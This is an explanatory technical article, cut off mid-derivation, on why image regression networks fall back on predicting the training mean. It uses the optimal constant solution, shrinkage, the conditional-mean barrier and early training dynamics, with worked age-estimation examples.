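# Why image regression models fall back on the training mean, and how to test for it

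## Image regression, constant predictions and shortcuts

Image regression is the prediction of a continuous number from an image, such as a person's age from a photograph of their face or a district's wealth from a satellite picture. Image classification instead assigns an image to one of a fixed set of categories. Most current systems for either task are neural networks, which developers fit to examples with known answers. A regression network sometimes returns nearly the same number for every image, often one close to the average of the answers in its examples. This failure is easy to miss because an average answer is seldom far off.

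A user of the forum for fast.ai, a deep-learning library, described a typical case in the thread *[SOLVED] Help! What am I doing wrong with my regression?*. The user trained a network to estimate age from UTKFace, a public collection of labelled face photographs, and it returned a number between 29 and 30 for every face. Bigger networks, extra layers, other image sizes and a different measure of error made no difference. But when the user sorted the same faces into six age bands, a small network reached 84% accuracy after three passes through the data, so the photographs contained information about age.

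The cause was a bug. The network produced its estimates as a column of numbers, while the library supplied the true ages as a flat list. When the software subtracted one from the other, it expanded both into a square grid, so each estimate was compared with every age in the batch. Matching estimates to their own images therefore didn't reduce the error, and the best value for every estimate was the same central age. Reshaping the output fixed the problem. Another user in the thread, who was estimating age from chest X-rays, also got the same answer for every image, but thought the average error of 7 to 8 was not too bad.

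### Training, testing and measuring error

Training begins with a set of images whose correct values, or labels, are known. A loss function turns the gap between the network's output and the label into a number, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the network's internal parameters a little at a time so that the average loss falls. Most of these parameters are weights, which multiply quantities computed from the image. The rest are bias terms, which the network adds whatever the image holds. In the last layer of a typical regression network the two come together as

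$$f(x) = w \cdot h(x) + b,$$

where $h(x)$ is the list of features that the earlier layers compute from image $x$. If $w \cdot h(x)$ is zero for every image, only $b$ is left, and the network returns $b$ each time. A constant prediction is therefore always available to a network of this form, and it takes no visual skill at all.

Developers then measure the error on a test set, a group of images held back from training. They usually create the training and test sets by splitting one collection at random, so the test images statistically resemble the training images. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input lacks that resemblance. A face under heavy digital noise is one example, and an X-ray from a hospital that supplied no training images may be another.

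Three measures of error recur in this field. Write $y_i$ for the labels of the $n$ test images, $\hat{y}_i$ for the predictions and $s^2$ for the variance of those labels, which is their average squared distance from their own mean. The measures are then the mean absolute error, the root mean squared error and the coefficient of determination:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |\hat{y}_i - y_i|, \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2}, \qquad R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{RMSE}^2}{s^2}.$$

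MAE and RMSE are in the units of the label, such as years, and RMSE gives large errors more weight. $R^2$ has no units. It compares the model's squared error with the squared error from always predicting the mean of the test labels. Perfect predictions score 1, always predicting that mean scores 0, and predictions with a larger squared error than that score below 0.

Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, use a constructed example to show how differently constant predictions score on these measures. The true values are the 21 whole numbers from 40 to 60. One predictor always returns 45, the mean of an imagined training set, and another always returns 50, the mean of the test values. A third returns the true value plus 15.

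| Predictor | MAE | RMSE | R² | Correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 45 (training mean) | 6.43 | 7.85 | −0.68 | undefined |
| Always 50 (test mean) | 5.24 | 6.06 | 0 | undefined |
| Truth plus 15 | 15.00 | 15.00 | −5.14 | 1.00 |

If the labels are ages, the model in the first row ignores its input and is off by about six and a half years on average, or 12% of the true age. Many people would accept that error. The best single model in Weights & Biases' *Age Estimation on the UTKFace Dataset* had an average MAE of 4.83 years across validation folds, on faces aged 0 to 116. A network that uses the faces across the whole human lifespan can therefore have nearly the same MAE as a constant prediction for people aged 40 to 60. An MAE means little unless it is compared with the spread of the labels, and this also applies to the X-ray user's 7 to 8.

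$R^2$ makes the comparison automatically, but a dummy model that always predicts the training mean can score below 0 on new data. In Inria's software tutorial *Comparing model performance with a simple baseline*, such a model scores exactly 0 on the training data. Its average on test data over 30 random splits is about −0.0002, because the training and test means differ very slightly. The −0.68 in the table comes from a much bigger gap between the means, 45 against 50. An $R^2$ well below zero for a constant model is thus a sign that the typical label has shifted between training and use.

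### The optimal constant solution

Some constants are better than others, and the best one has a name. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, define the optimal constant solution (OCS) as the single output that minimises the average training loss when the network must ignore the input:

$$f^*_{\text{constant}} = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i).$$

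Here $N$ is the number of training examples and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. The formula contains no image $x_i$, so the OCS depends only on the labels and the loss, and we can compute it before training begins.

Under squared error, the usual loss for regression, the OCS is the training mean, as the next section shows. Under absolute error it is the median; *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions* (2025) gives the corresponding result for predictions that use an input. In UTKFace, according to Weights & Biases, the average age is 33 and the median is 29, because a long tail of older people raises the average. The forum user guessed that 29 to 30 was the average age in the dataset, but it is much closer to the median. The user reported the same answer under both absolute and squared error, so absolute error alone can't explain it; their copy of the data may have had a different age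 mix. Anyone who suspects this failure should calculate the OCS for the loss they are using, from the labels in their own training set.

### Whether predicting the mean is a shortcut

The constant prediction does not seem to be a shortcut in the fairly exact sense used by Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020). *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. It arranges rules in nested groups, the widest of which contains every possible rule, including useless ones. Some of those rules fit the training data, and some of these also succeed on a test set from the same distribution. Only the intended solution keeps working when the data change in ways that should not matter. A shortcut is a rule that succeeds on the ordinary test set but is not the intended solution.

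Their toy example is a network that must tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network learns position, so it does well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy falls to chance when the shapes move. They cite a similar medical case, in which a pneumonia detector did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data and surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate.

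Predicting the mean has a similar result to shortcut learning. The loss is lower than for any other constant prediction and the MAE may look respectable, but the model has not learned the intended skill. Like a shortcut, it is also brittle, because its predictions get worse as soon as the population has a different average label, as in the 45 against 50 example.

But predicting the training mean is not a shortcut in this sense, because it ignores the image. Geirhos and colleagues describe a very similar rule that answers "star" whenever the image contains a white pixel. Every image in the set contains one, so the rule always answers "star". They classify it as a non-solution because it fails even on the training data. The training mean belongs in the same category, since its $R^2$ is zero on its own training set and its failure can be detected without unusual test images.

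Whether a rule "performs well", however, depends on the metric. In another of the constructed examples from Baygin and colleagues, 1% of cases are positive, and a rule that always answers "negative" scores 99% accuracy. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on positive and negative cases, is 50%, the same as random guessing. A benchmark that reported only accuracy would have counted this non-solution as a success. In regression, reporting MAE without a baseline can likewise make a constant prediction look successful. The mean is therefore best described as a non-solution that can pass a weak benchmark, and "shortcut" is better kept for rules that use a cue.

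Shortcuts also occur in regression. *Shortcut to Nowhere* (2026) describes attributes that track a continuous label in training but become unreliable in deployment, and notes that earlier research dealt mainly with classification. For example, the make of camera could become a shortcut for predicting age if one make was used mostly to photograph older people. The pneumonia detector shows how similar shortcuts and constant predictions can be, because a cue identifies the group and the prediction is then roughly that group's average.

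### Collapse, shrinkage and reversion

People use "predicting the mean" for at least three different behaviours, and they call for different checks.

In collapse to the mean, which is the forum user's problem, the model gives nearly the same output for every input, including training images, and that output is close to the training mean. Plotting predictions against labels for a few hundred training images shows the collapse as a flat line. A constant far from the mean suggests a fault in the pipeline more than a model converging to its best constant. The X-ray user described this at first, saying that the predictions were more or less constant but nowhere near the mean or median age of the sample.

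With shrinkage, the predictions vary with the image in the right direction but lie too close to the training mean, so the model overestimates the ages of young people and underestimates those of old people. Suppose the true ages are the 21 whole numbers from 40 to 60, and each prediction lies three quarters of the way from the true age to their mean, 50. The predictions would then run only from 47.5 to 52.5. The MAE would be about 3.9 and $R^2$ about 0.44, but the correlation with the true ages would still be 1, so a developer who checked only correlation would miss the problem.

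The model works on images like those in its training set, but its outputs drift toward the optimal constant solution (OCS) as images become less familiar. Kang and colleagues report this drift across eight datasets, including UTKFace. An ordinary test set contains no unfamiliar images, so it cannot reveal the drift. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) argue that drifting toward the OCS is in some respects more dangerous than making an absurd prediction, because people are less likely to question a plausible number in the middle of the range.

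The behaviours can occur together, as when a network shrinks its predictions on ordinary faces and reverts to the training mean on noisy ones. But evidence for one is poor evidence for another. A model that returns the training mean for a blank image may still predict accurately from real ones, whereas a collapsed model returns the mean for both.

### Galton's regression and neural regression collapse

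Two other ideas have confusingly similar names. The older one is regression toward the mean, which Francis Galton set out in 1886. *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* presented the height data behind it, and the statistical term "regression" comes from this work. According to Galton's later book *Natural Inheritance*, if a parent's height differs from the population average, the sons' heights differ from it in the same direction by a third as much, on average. A father six inches taller than average would have sons about two inches taller than average.

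Nothing about this is special to heredity. As *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* explains, it occurs whenever two paired measurements are less than perfectly correlated. *Imprecision Can Promote Illusions of Understanding* works through an example in which parents and children both average 68.2 inches, their standard deviations are 2 and 2.8 inches, and the correlation is 0.5. The line that best predicts a child's height from a parent's has a slope of

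$$r\,\frac{SD_Y}{SD_X} = 0.5 \times \frac{2.8}{2} = 0.7,$$

so a parent of 70.2 inches has an expected child of 69.6 inches. The parent stands one standard deviation above average and the expected child only half of one.

This is a fact about pairs of measurements, with no training or neural network involved, and it does not reduce the spread of the second set. In the example, the children's heights vary more than the parents', whereas a collapsed model's outputs have almost no spread. Galton's arithmetic is still relevant to shrinkage, because a predictor working from an imperfect measurement should return values less extreme than the labels. Some narrowing of the predictions is therefore correct, and only excessive narrowing points to a fault in the model.

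Neural regression collapse occurs in networks that predict well. In *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024) found that during training the last-layer features $h(x)$ settle into a space with as many dimensions as there are numbers to predict. For age, that space is a line. They also found that the collapse requires some weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, found the same pattern in earlier layers, including in a network that predicts ages in UTKFace. Different faces still land at different points along the line, so the predicted ages vary.

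## Why squared error favours the mean when the image says little

A network that must predict the same age for every photograph minimises squared error on the training set by predicting the mean of the training labels. The proof takes a few lines of algebra, and nearly everything else about predicting the mean follows from applying this result to smaller groups of images.

### The best single number

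Call the constant $c$. Its average squared error on the $N$ training labels is

$$L(c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i - c)^2.$$

The derivative with respect to $c$ is $-\frac{2}{N}\sum_i (y_i - c)$. It equals zero only when the errors above and below $c$ cancel, which happens when $c$ is the mean label $\bar{y}$. To see what any other constant costs, write $y_i - c$ as $(y_i - \bar{y}) + (\bar{y} - c)$ and expand the square. The cross term vanishes because deviations from a mean always add up to zero, so

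$$L(c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i - \bar{y})^2 + (\bar{y} - c)^2.$$

The first term is the variance of the labels, which does not depend on $c$. The second is the error added when $c$ differs from the mean. If the training ages are 20, 30 and 70, guessing the mean, 40, gives an average squared error of about 467. Guessing 30 gives about 567, which is exactly $10^2$ higher.

### The best prediction from an image

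When the prediction can depend on the image, the network must still give the same number for all training photographs that carry the same information. The argument above therefore applies to each such group separately, and the best prediction is the group's mean label. This is the conditional mean, $E[Y|X]$, where $X$ is the image and $Y$ the label.

Real photographs are almost never identical, so the piles are only a picture. The result doesn't depend on them. Bishop (1994), in *Mixture Density Networks*, derived it for neural networks by assuming unlimited data and a very flexible network. Chen (2026), in *The conditional-mean barrier*, proves it for any relationship between input and label, provided the label has a finite variance. Write $m(X)$ for the conditional mean and $f(X)$ for whatever the network predicts. Then

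$$E\big[(Y - f(X))^2\big] = E\big[(m(X) - f(X))^2\big] + E\big[\text{Var}(Y|X)\big].$$

As before, we split the error into $Y - m(X)$ and $m(X) - f(X)$ and expand the square. For any given image, the second term is fixed and the first averages to zero, so the cross term also averages to zero.

Only the first term on the right contains $f$, and it reaches zero when the network predicts the conditional mean. The other term is the spread of ages among people whose photographs carry the same information. Reaching zero requires that the network can represent $m(X)$ and that training finds it, and neither is guaranteed. It doesn't require labels with a bell-shaped distribution or a straight-line relationship.

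### How the label variance splits

Put the best constant, $E[Y]$, in place of $f(X)$ in the last equation and it becomes the law of total variance:

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \text{Var}(E[Y|X]) + E[\text{Var}(Y|X)].$$

The left side is the squared error of always predicting the mean. The term $\text{Var}(E[Y|X])$ measures how much the best prediction varies between images, which is the part of the variance that the images can explain. The unexplained part is $E[\text{Var}(Y|X)]$.

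Take photographs so blurred that they reveal only whether the person is a child or an adult, with equal numbers of each. Suppose the children have a mean age of 10 and a standard deviation (SD) of 4, and the adults a mean of 50 and an SD of 16. The best predictions are 10 and 50. Each lies 20 years from the overall mean of 30, so the explained part is $20^2 = 400$. The variances within the groups are 16 and 256, which average 136. The total is 536, and the highest possible $R^2$ is

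$$R^2_{\max} = \frac{\text{Var}(E[Y|X])}{\text{Var}(Y)} = \frac{400}{536} \approx 0.75.$$

If the blur were so heavy that even children and adults looked alike, $E[Y|X]$ would be 30 for every photograph. The explained part would be zero, and the constant prediction would equal the conditional mean.

### What a network should predict from part of the image

A network may not use everything in the image. Its earlier layers reduce the image to some statistic $S$ (any quantity computed from the image), and the prediction can depend only on $S$. The same proof holds with $S$ in place of $X$, so the network's best possible prediction is $E[Y|S]$, the average label among all cases with the same value of $S$.

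This rule produces different behaviours depending on the statistic $S$. If $S$ is empty, because the features take the same value for every image, $E[Y|S]$ is the training mean. If $S$ is a noisy cue to the label, such as a blurred impression of wrinkles, $E[Y|S]$ moves with the cue but stays closer to the mean than the cue does, which is called shrinkage. If $S$ is an irrelevant attribute, such as the make of camera, $E[Y|S]$ is the mean age of the people photographed with that make in the training set. The loss does not penalise the use of such a cue as long as it predicts the label in training.

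Using $S$ instead of the full image has a cost, which comes from putting $E[Y|S]$ in place of $f(X)$:

$$E[\text{Var}(Y|S)] = E[\text{Var}(Y|X)] + E\big[(E[Y|X] - E[Y|S])^2\big].$$

The last term is the signal that was in the image but not in $S$, which a better network could recover. The term before it would remain for any network that sees only these images.

So an error is irreducible only relative to some stated information. One of Chen's demonstrations shows this using Lorenz–96, a simplified model of the atmosphere in which slow variables interact with fast ones. The task was to predict the combined effect of the fast variables on one slow variable, given only that variable and its two neighbours. The chosen model left about 26% of the variance unexplained, and Chen treats this as irreducible from those three inputs. As Chen points out, including more neighbours would define a different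 conditional distribution, and its irreducible error might be lower.

### An age example in full

Suppose ages follow a normal distribution with mean 40 and SD 15. The network extracts one cue from each photograph, equal to the true age plus independent normal noise that also has an SD of 15. A cue of 70 might come from a 70-year-old, a 55-year-old whose noise was +15, or an 85-year-old whose noise was −15. This population has many more 55-year-olds than 85-year-olds, so the best guess is well below 70.

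For normal variables the conditional mean is a straight line in the cue. Its slope is the covariance of age and cue divided by the variance of the cue. The covariance is just the variance of age, $15^2 = 225$, since the noise is unrelated to age. The variance of the cue is $225 + 225 = 450$. Hence

$$E[\text{age}\,|\,\text{cue}] = 40 + \frac{225}{450}(\text{cue} - 40) = 40 + 0.5\,(\text{cue} - 40).$$

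The cues of 70-year-olds average 70, so the predictions for them average 55. The predictions for 20-year-olds average 30. Individual predictions still vary. A 70-year-old with a cue of 85 gets a prediction of 62.5, and one with a cue of 55 gets 47.5.

The predictions have a variance of $0.5^2 \times 450 = 112.5$, which leaves $225 - 112.5 = 112.5$ unexplained. The RMSE is the square root of that, about 10.6 years, and $R^2$ is 0.5. For normal errors centred on zero, the MAE is about 0.80 times the RMSE. The table compares predicting the conditional mean with ignoring the cue and with using the cue's value as the prediction.

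| Prediction | RMSE | MAE | R² | Average for 70-year-olds | Average for 20-year-olds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 40 | 15.0 | 12.0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| The cue itself | 15.0 | 12.0 | 0 | 70 | 20 |
| 40 + 0.5(cue − 40) | 10.6 | 8.5 | 0.5 | 55 | 30 |

If a model predicts the age the cue indicates, its predictions are right on average at every true age, but overall they are no more accurate than if it ignored the photograph. Moving each prediction halfway back to the mean halves the variance of the error.

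Whether this shrinkage counts as a bias depends on how we group people. People who get a prediction of 55 are 55 on average, but people who are 70 get an average prediction of 55, which is 15 years too low. *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference* (Lee and Chen, 2026) draws the same distinction for ordinary least squares, which fits a linear model by minimising squared error. Under the usual assumptions, the model's predictions are unbiased for a given input but biased for a given outcome.

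They also show that the slope of the prediction against the true value equals $R^2$. In the age example the slope is easy to read off, because true ages of 20 and 70 are 50 years apart and their average predictions are 25 years apart. The general reason is that the error left by a conditional mean $\hat{Y}$ is uncorrelated with $\hat{Y}$ itself, since any correlation would be signal still to extract. The covariance of $\hat{Y}$ with $Y$ is therefore just the variance of $\hat{Y}$, and

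$$\text{slope} = \frac{\text{Cov}(\hat{Y}, Y)}{\text{Var}(Y)} = \frac{\text{Var}(\hat{Y})}{\text{Var}(Y)} = R^2 = \frac{112.5}{225} = 0.5.$$

A correct model therefore produces a slope below 1 whenever its information is incomplete. A slope below $R^2$ is more suspicious because, if the predictions have the right average, spreading them out would lower the squared error. The shrunken predictions in the previous section's example had a slope of 0.25 and an $R^2$ of about 0.44, so they were too narrow even by the standard of squared error.

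Lee and Chen propose a regression method that forces the slope up to 1, because shrunken predictions distort later analyses. For instance, if a researcher regresses predicted age on some health measure, the estimated effect is $R^2$ times its true size, provided the measure is related to the predictions only through true age. But forcing the slope up to 1 also increases the prediction error. In the example, the only linear prediction with a slope of 1 and the right average is the raw cue, whose RMSE is 15. That may be acceptable to someone who needs unbiased averages at each true age, but not to someone who wants the most accurate guess for one photograph.

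More training data would not remove the shrinkage either. Ting (2024), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values*, analyses the same effect in astronomy, where models estimate the properties of stars from noisy spectra. In the simplest linear case, the slope shrinks by the factor

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{1 + (\sigma_{\text{noise}}/\sigma_{\text{signal}})^2},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{noise}}$ is the SD of the noise in the input and $\sigma_{\text{signal}}$ the SD of the true input values. Equal SDs give 0.5, as in the age example, and a signal ten times as variable as the noise gives 0.99. The number of training examples doesn't appear. Noise in the labels doesn't appear either, because it makes the fitted slope less certain without pulling it toward zero.

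Ting checked this by simulation, using 10,000 examples with exact labels and true inputs spread evenly over their range. The slope still came out at 0.5 when noise and signal were equal. A shortage of extreme cases could not explain this, because the extremes were as common as the middle.

Ting treats the effect as a bias that astronomers need to correct. For prediction, though, the shrunken slope is right as long as future inputs are as noisy as the training inputs. But if a better camera removed all the noise from the cue in the age example, a model trained on the old photographs would still predict 55 for every 70-year-old, even though the cue now gave their exact age.

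### What other losses favour

Squared error makes the mean the best single forecast. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) gives the general rule that the best single forecast is the number that minimises the expected loss, so a different loss can favour a different number.

The median is the constant that minimises absolute error. Raising a constant $c$ by a small amount increases the error by that amount for every label below $c$ and reduces it by the same amount for every label above $c$, so the total error is lowest when half the labels lie on each side. A label's distance from $c$ does not affect this balance, so making the oldest person in a dataset 20 years older would raise the mean but not change the median.

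Some networks predict both a mean $\mu$ and a variance $v$, and train on the Gaussian negative log-likelihood. Apart from constants, the loss for one label $y$ is $\log v + (y - \mu)^2/v$. For a constant prediction, the best $\mu$ is still the training mean, and setting the derivative with respect to $v$ to zero gives the full variance of the labels. Kang and colleagues derive the same solution and note that this spread is usually much larger than the spread for any particular image. In the age example, the predicted SD would be 15 with no cue and 10.6 with one. A large predicted variance can therefore show that the network has no information about the label. An ordinary regression network gives only the mean, so a prediction of 40 looks the same whether it comes from a blank frame or a clear photograph of a 40-year-old.

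Developers sometimes divide the range of ages into bins and train the network as a classifier with cross-entropy loss. If a share $p_k$ of the labels falls in bin $k$ and the network always gives that bin probability $q_k$, the average loss is $-\sum_k p_k \log q_k$. Moving a little probability from one bin to another stops reducing the loss when $p_k/q_k$ is the same for every bin. The $p_k$ and the $q_k$ each sum to 1, so that ratio must be 1, and the best constant output is the histogram of the training labels.

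The differences are clearest when the labels have two peaks, such as when half the people in a dataset are exactly 10 years old and the other half are exactly 50.

| Loss | Best output without the image | For ages half 10, half 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Mean | 30 |
| Absolute error | Median | Any age from 10 to 50 |
| Gaussian likelihood | Mean and full label variance | Mean 30, SD 20 |
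| Cross-entropy over bins | Label histogram | Half on the bin with 10, half on the bin with 50 |

If half the people in a dataset are 10 years old and half are 50, the constant prediction with the lowest average squared error is 30, even though nobody is that age. It is always wrong by 20 years, so its average squared error is 400. Predicting 10 is exactly right half the time and wrong by 40 years otherwise, which averages 800.

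The same thing happens when the prediction does depend on the input. Bishop warns that the average of several correct answers need not be correct. In his robot arm example, more than one set of joint angles may put the hand in the same place, but the average of two such sets may put it somewhere else. For an image that suggests either a child or an adult of 50, a squared-error model predicts an age in between that fits neither, so we can infer very little about the person's likely age from a prediction near the mean.

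The choice of loss also affects how we judge a model. Gneiting simulated a daily asset value that usually stays low and occasionally jumps. Over 100,000 forecasts, a forecaster who knew the true conditional mean each day had a mean absolute error of 0.97, while one who forecast 0.05 every day had 0.96. Under squared error the informed forecaster did much better, with 5.07 against 7.61. The constant forecast had the lower absolute error only because that measure does not reward forecasting the mean. A third forecaster, who had the same information as the first but gave the conditional median, had a mean absolute error of 0.86.

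*Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) includes a similar case among forecasters who all used information. Under absolute error, the order of the top two depended on whether they submitted their means or their medians. A developer who trains on squared error and reports only MAE can have the same problem, especially if the labels have a long tail. The fair constant baseline is the training median for MAE and the training mean for RMSE.

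### The conditional-mean barrier

Chen uses the term "conditional-mean barrier" for the point at which a model predicts $E[Y|X]$ but still makes errors. The remaining squared error is $E[\text{Var}(Y|X)]$. Making the network wider or deeper can't reduce this error, because it can only bring predictions closer to $E[Y|X]$. The argument covers every deterministic model, meaning one that always returns the same number for the same input.

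Chen demonstrated this limit with synthetic data in which each input $x$ has two equally likely labels, one above and one below a wavy curve, so the conditional mean runs between them. The curve accounts for a variance of 0.5 and the random choice of label for 0.295, so the highest possible $R^2$ is $0.5/0.795 \approx 0.629$. Chen fitted polynomials of increasing degree to 800 examples, and test $R^2$ rose quickly before levelling off near this maximum. At degree 9, $R^2$ was 0.620 and the mean squared error was 0.302, compared with the lowest possible error of 0.295. Higher degrees did not move $R^2$ closer to 1.

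Letting the model add randomness to its output doesn't help. Chen also trained a model that learned how much random noise to add. Under squared error, training cut the noise's average variance from 0.64 to about 0.0000001, because noise only added to the loss. To describe both possible labels, the model needs a loss that scores a whole distribution. Such a loss would represent the uncertainty better, but only more informative inputs would lower the squared error of the best single guess.

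Nobody knows the floor in advance, so an $R^2$ of 0.6 could come from either a weak model or a hard problem. In Chen's test, the developer checks whether the model's errors on held-out data correlate with any feature that the model did not fit. The square of the correlation is the share of the remaining error variance that a simple correction with that feature would remove. For a degree-2 polynomial, which was too simple, correcting with one feature could remove about 43%. For the degree-9 polynomial, no feature tried could remove more than about 0.1%, below the 1% that Chen had set as worth pursuing.

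A bigger model, better training or more data may help if such structure remains and the error is too large for the task, but they probably won't if none remains. The test's weak point is the choice of features, because a bad model can pass if nobody tests the feature it missed. Chen regards that as the more dangerous mistake. It is a bigger worry for photographs than for Chen's demonstrations, which have one or three inputs, because a face photograph has many thousands of pixels and no developer can test every pattern in them. Finding no structure in a network's errors is therefore fairly weak evidence that the photographs contain no more useful information.

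### Missing information and missed signal

An image can determine the label completely and still be useless to a particular kind of model. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages. In principle the ciphertext contains all the information in the plain text, but a reader who can't break the code learns nothing from it.

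They therefore measure information relative to a family of models, such as all linear models or all networks of a certain design:

$$\text{usable information} = L_{\text{without}} - L_{\text{with}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{without}}$ is the lowest average loss that any model in the family can reach without the input, and $L_{\text{with}}$ is the lowest with it. The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the label. For linear models whose predictions are normal distributions with a suitable fixed variance, the difference equals the best achievable $R^2$ times the variance of the labels. Xu and colleagues require every family to include models that ignore the input, so the difference is never negative. A regression network meets this condition because it can always return its bias term.

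Processing can increase usable information, as decryption does. The early layers of a network do something similar when they turn pixels into features that a simple last layer can use. Whether predicting the mean is a failure therefore depends on the model family. If no model in the family can beat the constant prediction, the constant is the best that family can do, though a different family might do better.

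The right amount of shrinkage also depends on how much information the image contains. In the age example, 55 is the right average prediction for 70-year-olds if the photograph contains a single cue with a noise SD of 15. Suppose it also contains a second, equally noisy cue whose noise is independent of the first. Averaging the two cues halves the noise variance to 112.5 and raises the best slope to $225/337.5 \approx 0.67$. Predictions for 70-year-olds would then average 60, and the RMSE would fall from 10.6 to 8.7. A network that used only the first cue could make the best predictions possible from that cue and still miss usable signal in the photograph.

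Predicting the mean can therefore be the correct response to missing information, and it is a failure only when the model missed usable information in the image. In the age example, 40 is the right answer for a blank frame. The forum user's model failed when it predicted the same age for every face, because those photographs contained usable information about age.

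## How training reaches the constant prediction and sometimes stays there

Networks that eventually predict well often learn the constant prediction first. A network that collapses to the mean may therefore have stalled after this first stage of training. Several faults can cause this, and most leave traces in the loss curve or the weights.

### Why networks learn the mean first

Suppose the training ages have a mean of 40 and an SD of 15, and the network's outputs start near zero. The mean squared error then starts at about $40^2 + 15^2 = 1825$. Raising the last bias term, a single parameter, to 40 removes 1600 of that, or 88%. Almost every face pushes this bias up at first, because almost every output is too low. To reduce the error further, the network needs to learn features that differ between young and old faces, which takes longer.

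Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, worked out the order of learning for deep linear networks. These networks only multiply the input by one weight matrix after another, so they can only represent linear relationships. But their weights change nonlinearly during training, and under some conditions an exact formula describes the change. Their main model has two layers, starts from small weights and learns by gradient descent on squared error.

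The formula splits the task into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern in the inputs with a pattern in the outputs, and its singular value $s$ measures how strongly the two go together in the training data. The strength of a mode in the network at time $t$ is

$$a(t) = \frac{s/d}{1 - \left(1 - \frac{s}{d\,a_0}\right)e^{-2st/\tau}},$$

where $d$ measures how strongly the input pattern appears in the data, $a_0$ is the starting strength and $\tau$ is a time constant that depends on the learning rate. The curve is S-shaped, with a long flat start, a fast rise and a final level of $s/d$. Take $d = 1$ and $a_0 = 0.001$. A mode with $s = 4$ reaches half its final strength after about $1.0\tau$, while one with $s = 1$ needs about $3.5\tau$.

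A bias term in the first layer is equivalent to an extra input that always equals 1. Since every example shares that input, it strengthens the mode that links the average input to the average output. In Rubruck and colleagues' normalisation, the bias adds 1 to the square of this mode's singular value, even if the bias starts at zero. For any input, this mode contributes a multiple of the average label to the output. The mode with the largest singular value grows fastest, so the outputs move towards the optimal constant solution (OCS) before the network learns to distinguish the inputs.

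The theorem that this mode always comes first holds only if the data meet certain conditions. The dot products between all pairs of training inputs form one table, and those between all pairs of labels form another. No other mode may tie with the constant one, every entry in both tables must be positive, and all rows within a table must have the same total. Roughly, this means no example can be more typical than another. The main task in the study has this symmetry by design, but natural photographs have it only approximately.

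Ordinary age regression doesn't meet the condition. When the label is a single number, the similarity of two labels is their product, so a 70-year-old's row has a bigger total than a 20-year-old's. With positive entries, the totals could be equal only if everyone were the same age.

A simpler result from the same work does carry over. For a bias $b$ in the last layer, squared error gives

$$\tau\frac{db}{dt} = \bar{y} - \text{average output}.$$

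While the weights are still small, the average output is roughly the last-layer bias $b$, so $b(t) \approx \bar{y}(1 - e^{-t/\tau})$ and the bias covers 95% of the distance to the mean label within $3\tau$. This holds even if the data has no symmetry. Small starting weights slow the growth of a first-layer bias but not of the last-layer bias.

### Signs of the early phase in image networks

Rubruck and colleagues looked for the same phase in convolutional networks, the usual nonlinear networks for images. Their main task used eight classes of handwritten digits from MNIST. Each class had several labels arranged in a three-level hierarchy, and some classes shared labels. Another version used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles.

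Three signs of the OCS appeared early in training:

- The outputs changed, but by the same amount for every input.
- The networks' correct-rejection scores, which measure how close an output is to zero where the label is zero, approached the scores that the OCS would get.
- The distance between the average output and the OCS fell almost to zero.

The distance is weak evidence without the other two signs, because the outputs of an accurate model also average out to the mean label.

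Convolutional networks without bias terms still moved toward the OCS early in training on ordinary MNIST images, probably because the images resemble one another and their shared features act as the constant input. To test this, Rubruck and colleagues put each digit class in its own part of a larger image so that the classes no longer overlapped. The early move toward the OCS then disappeared.

None of these tasks has a continuous label. CelebA is the closest to age estimation. The networks there had to detect 40 attributes in photographs of faces, and they also moved toward the OCS. An early constant phase is likely in regression as well, because most of the experiments used squared error and the argument about the last bias applies to any numerical label. We can't tell from the classification results how long that phase would last.

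The phase can also be hard to see when developers standardise the labels, as many do, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the SD. The OCS is then zero, and a network with small starting outputs is already close to it before the first update. The only visible sign is a flat stretch at the start of the loss curve, at a squared error of about 1.

### Why a network may never leave this phase

A period of flat loss early in training is normal for networks with hidden layers. *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (Ziyin and Ueda, 2022) reports that linear networks with one or more hidden layers stayed near their starting loss for a long time before it dropped, while plain linear regression improved at once. The question is why some networks never reach the drop.

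A model takes longer to move away from the constant prediction when the signal is weak. In the formula above, cutting $s$ from 1 to 0.1 raises the time to half strength from about $3.5\tau$ to $23\tau$, and a developer may stop training before then. For some problems, longer training won't help much. *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network* (2022) gives future prices in finance as a case where the signal is extremely weak, and a nearly constant prediction of those prices may be close to the best available.

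Weight decay can remove a weak signal altogether. Take one input $x$ and one label $y$, both standardised, with a positive correlation $c$. The network has a single hidden unit and predicts $uwx$, where $u$ and $w$ are its weights. With a penalty of strength $\gamma$, the loss is

$$1 - 2c\,uw + u^2w^2 + \gamma(u^2 + w^2).$$

For any given product $uw$, the penalty is smallest when the two weights are equal in size. Minimising what is left gives a slope of

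$$uw = \max(c - \gamma,\; 0).$$

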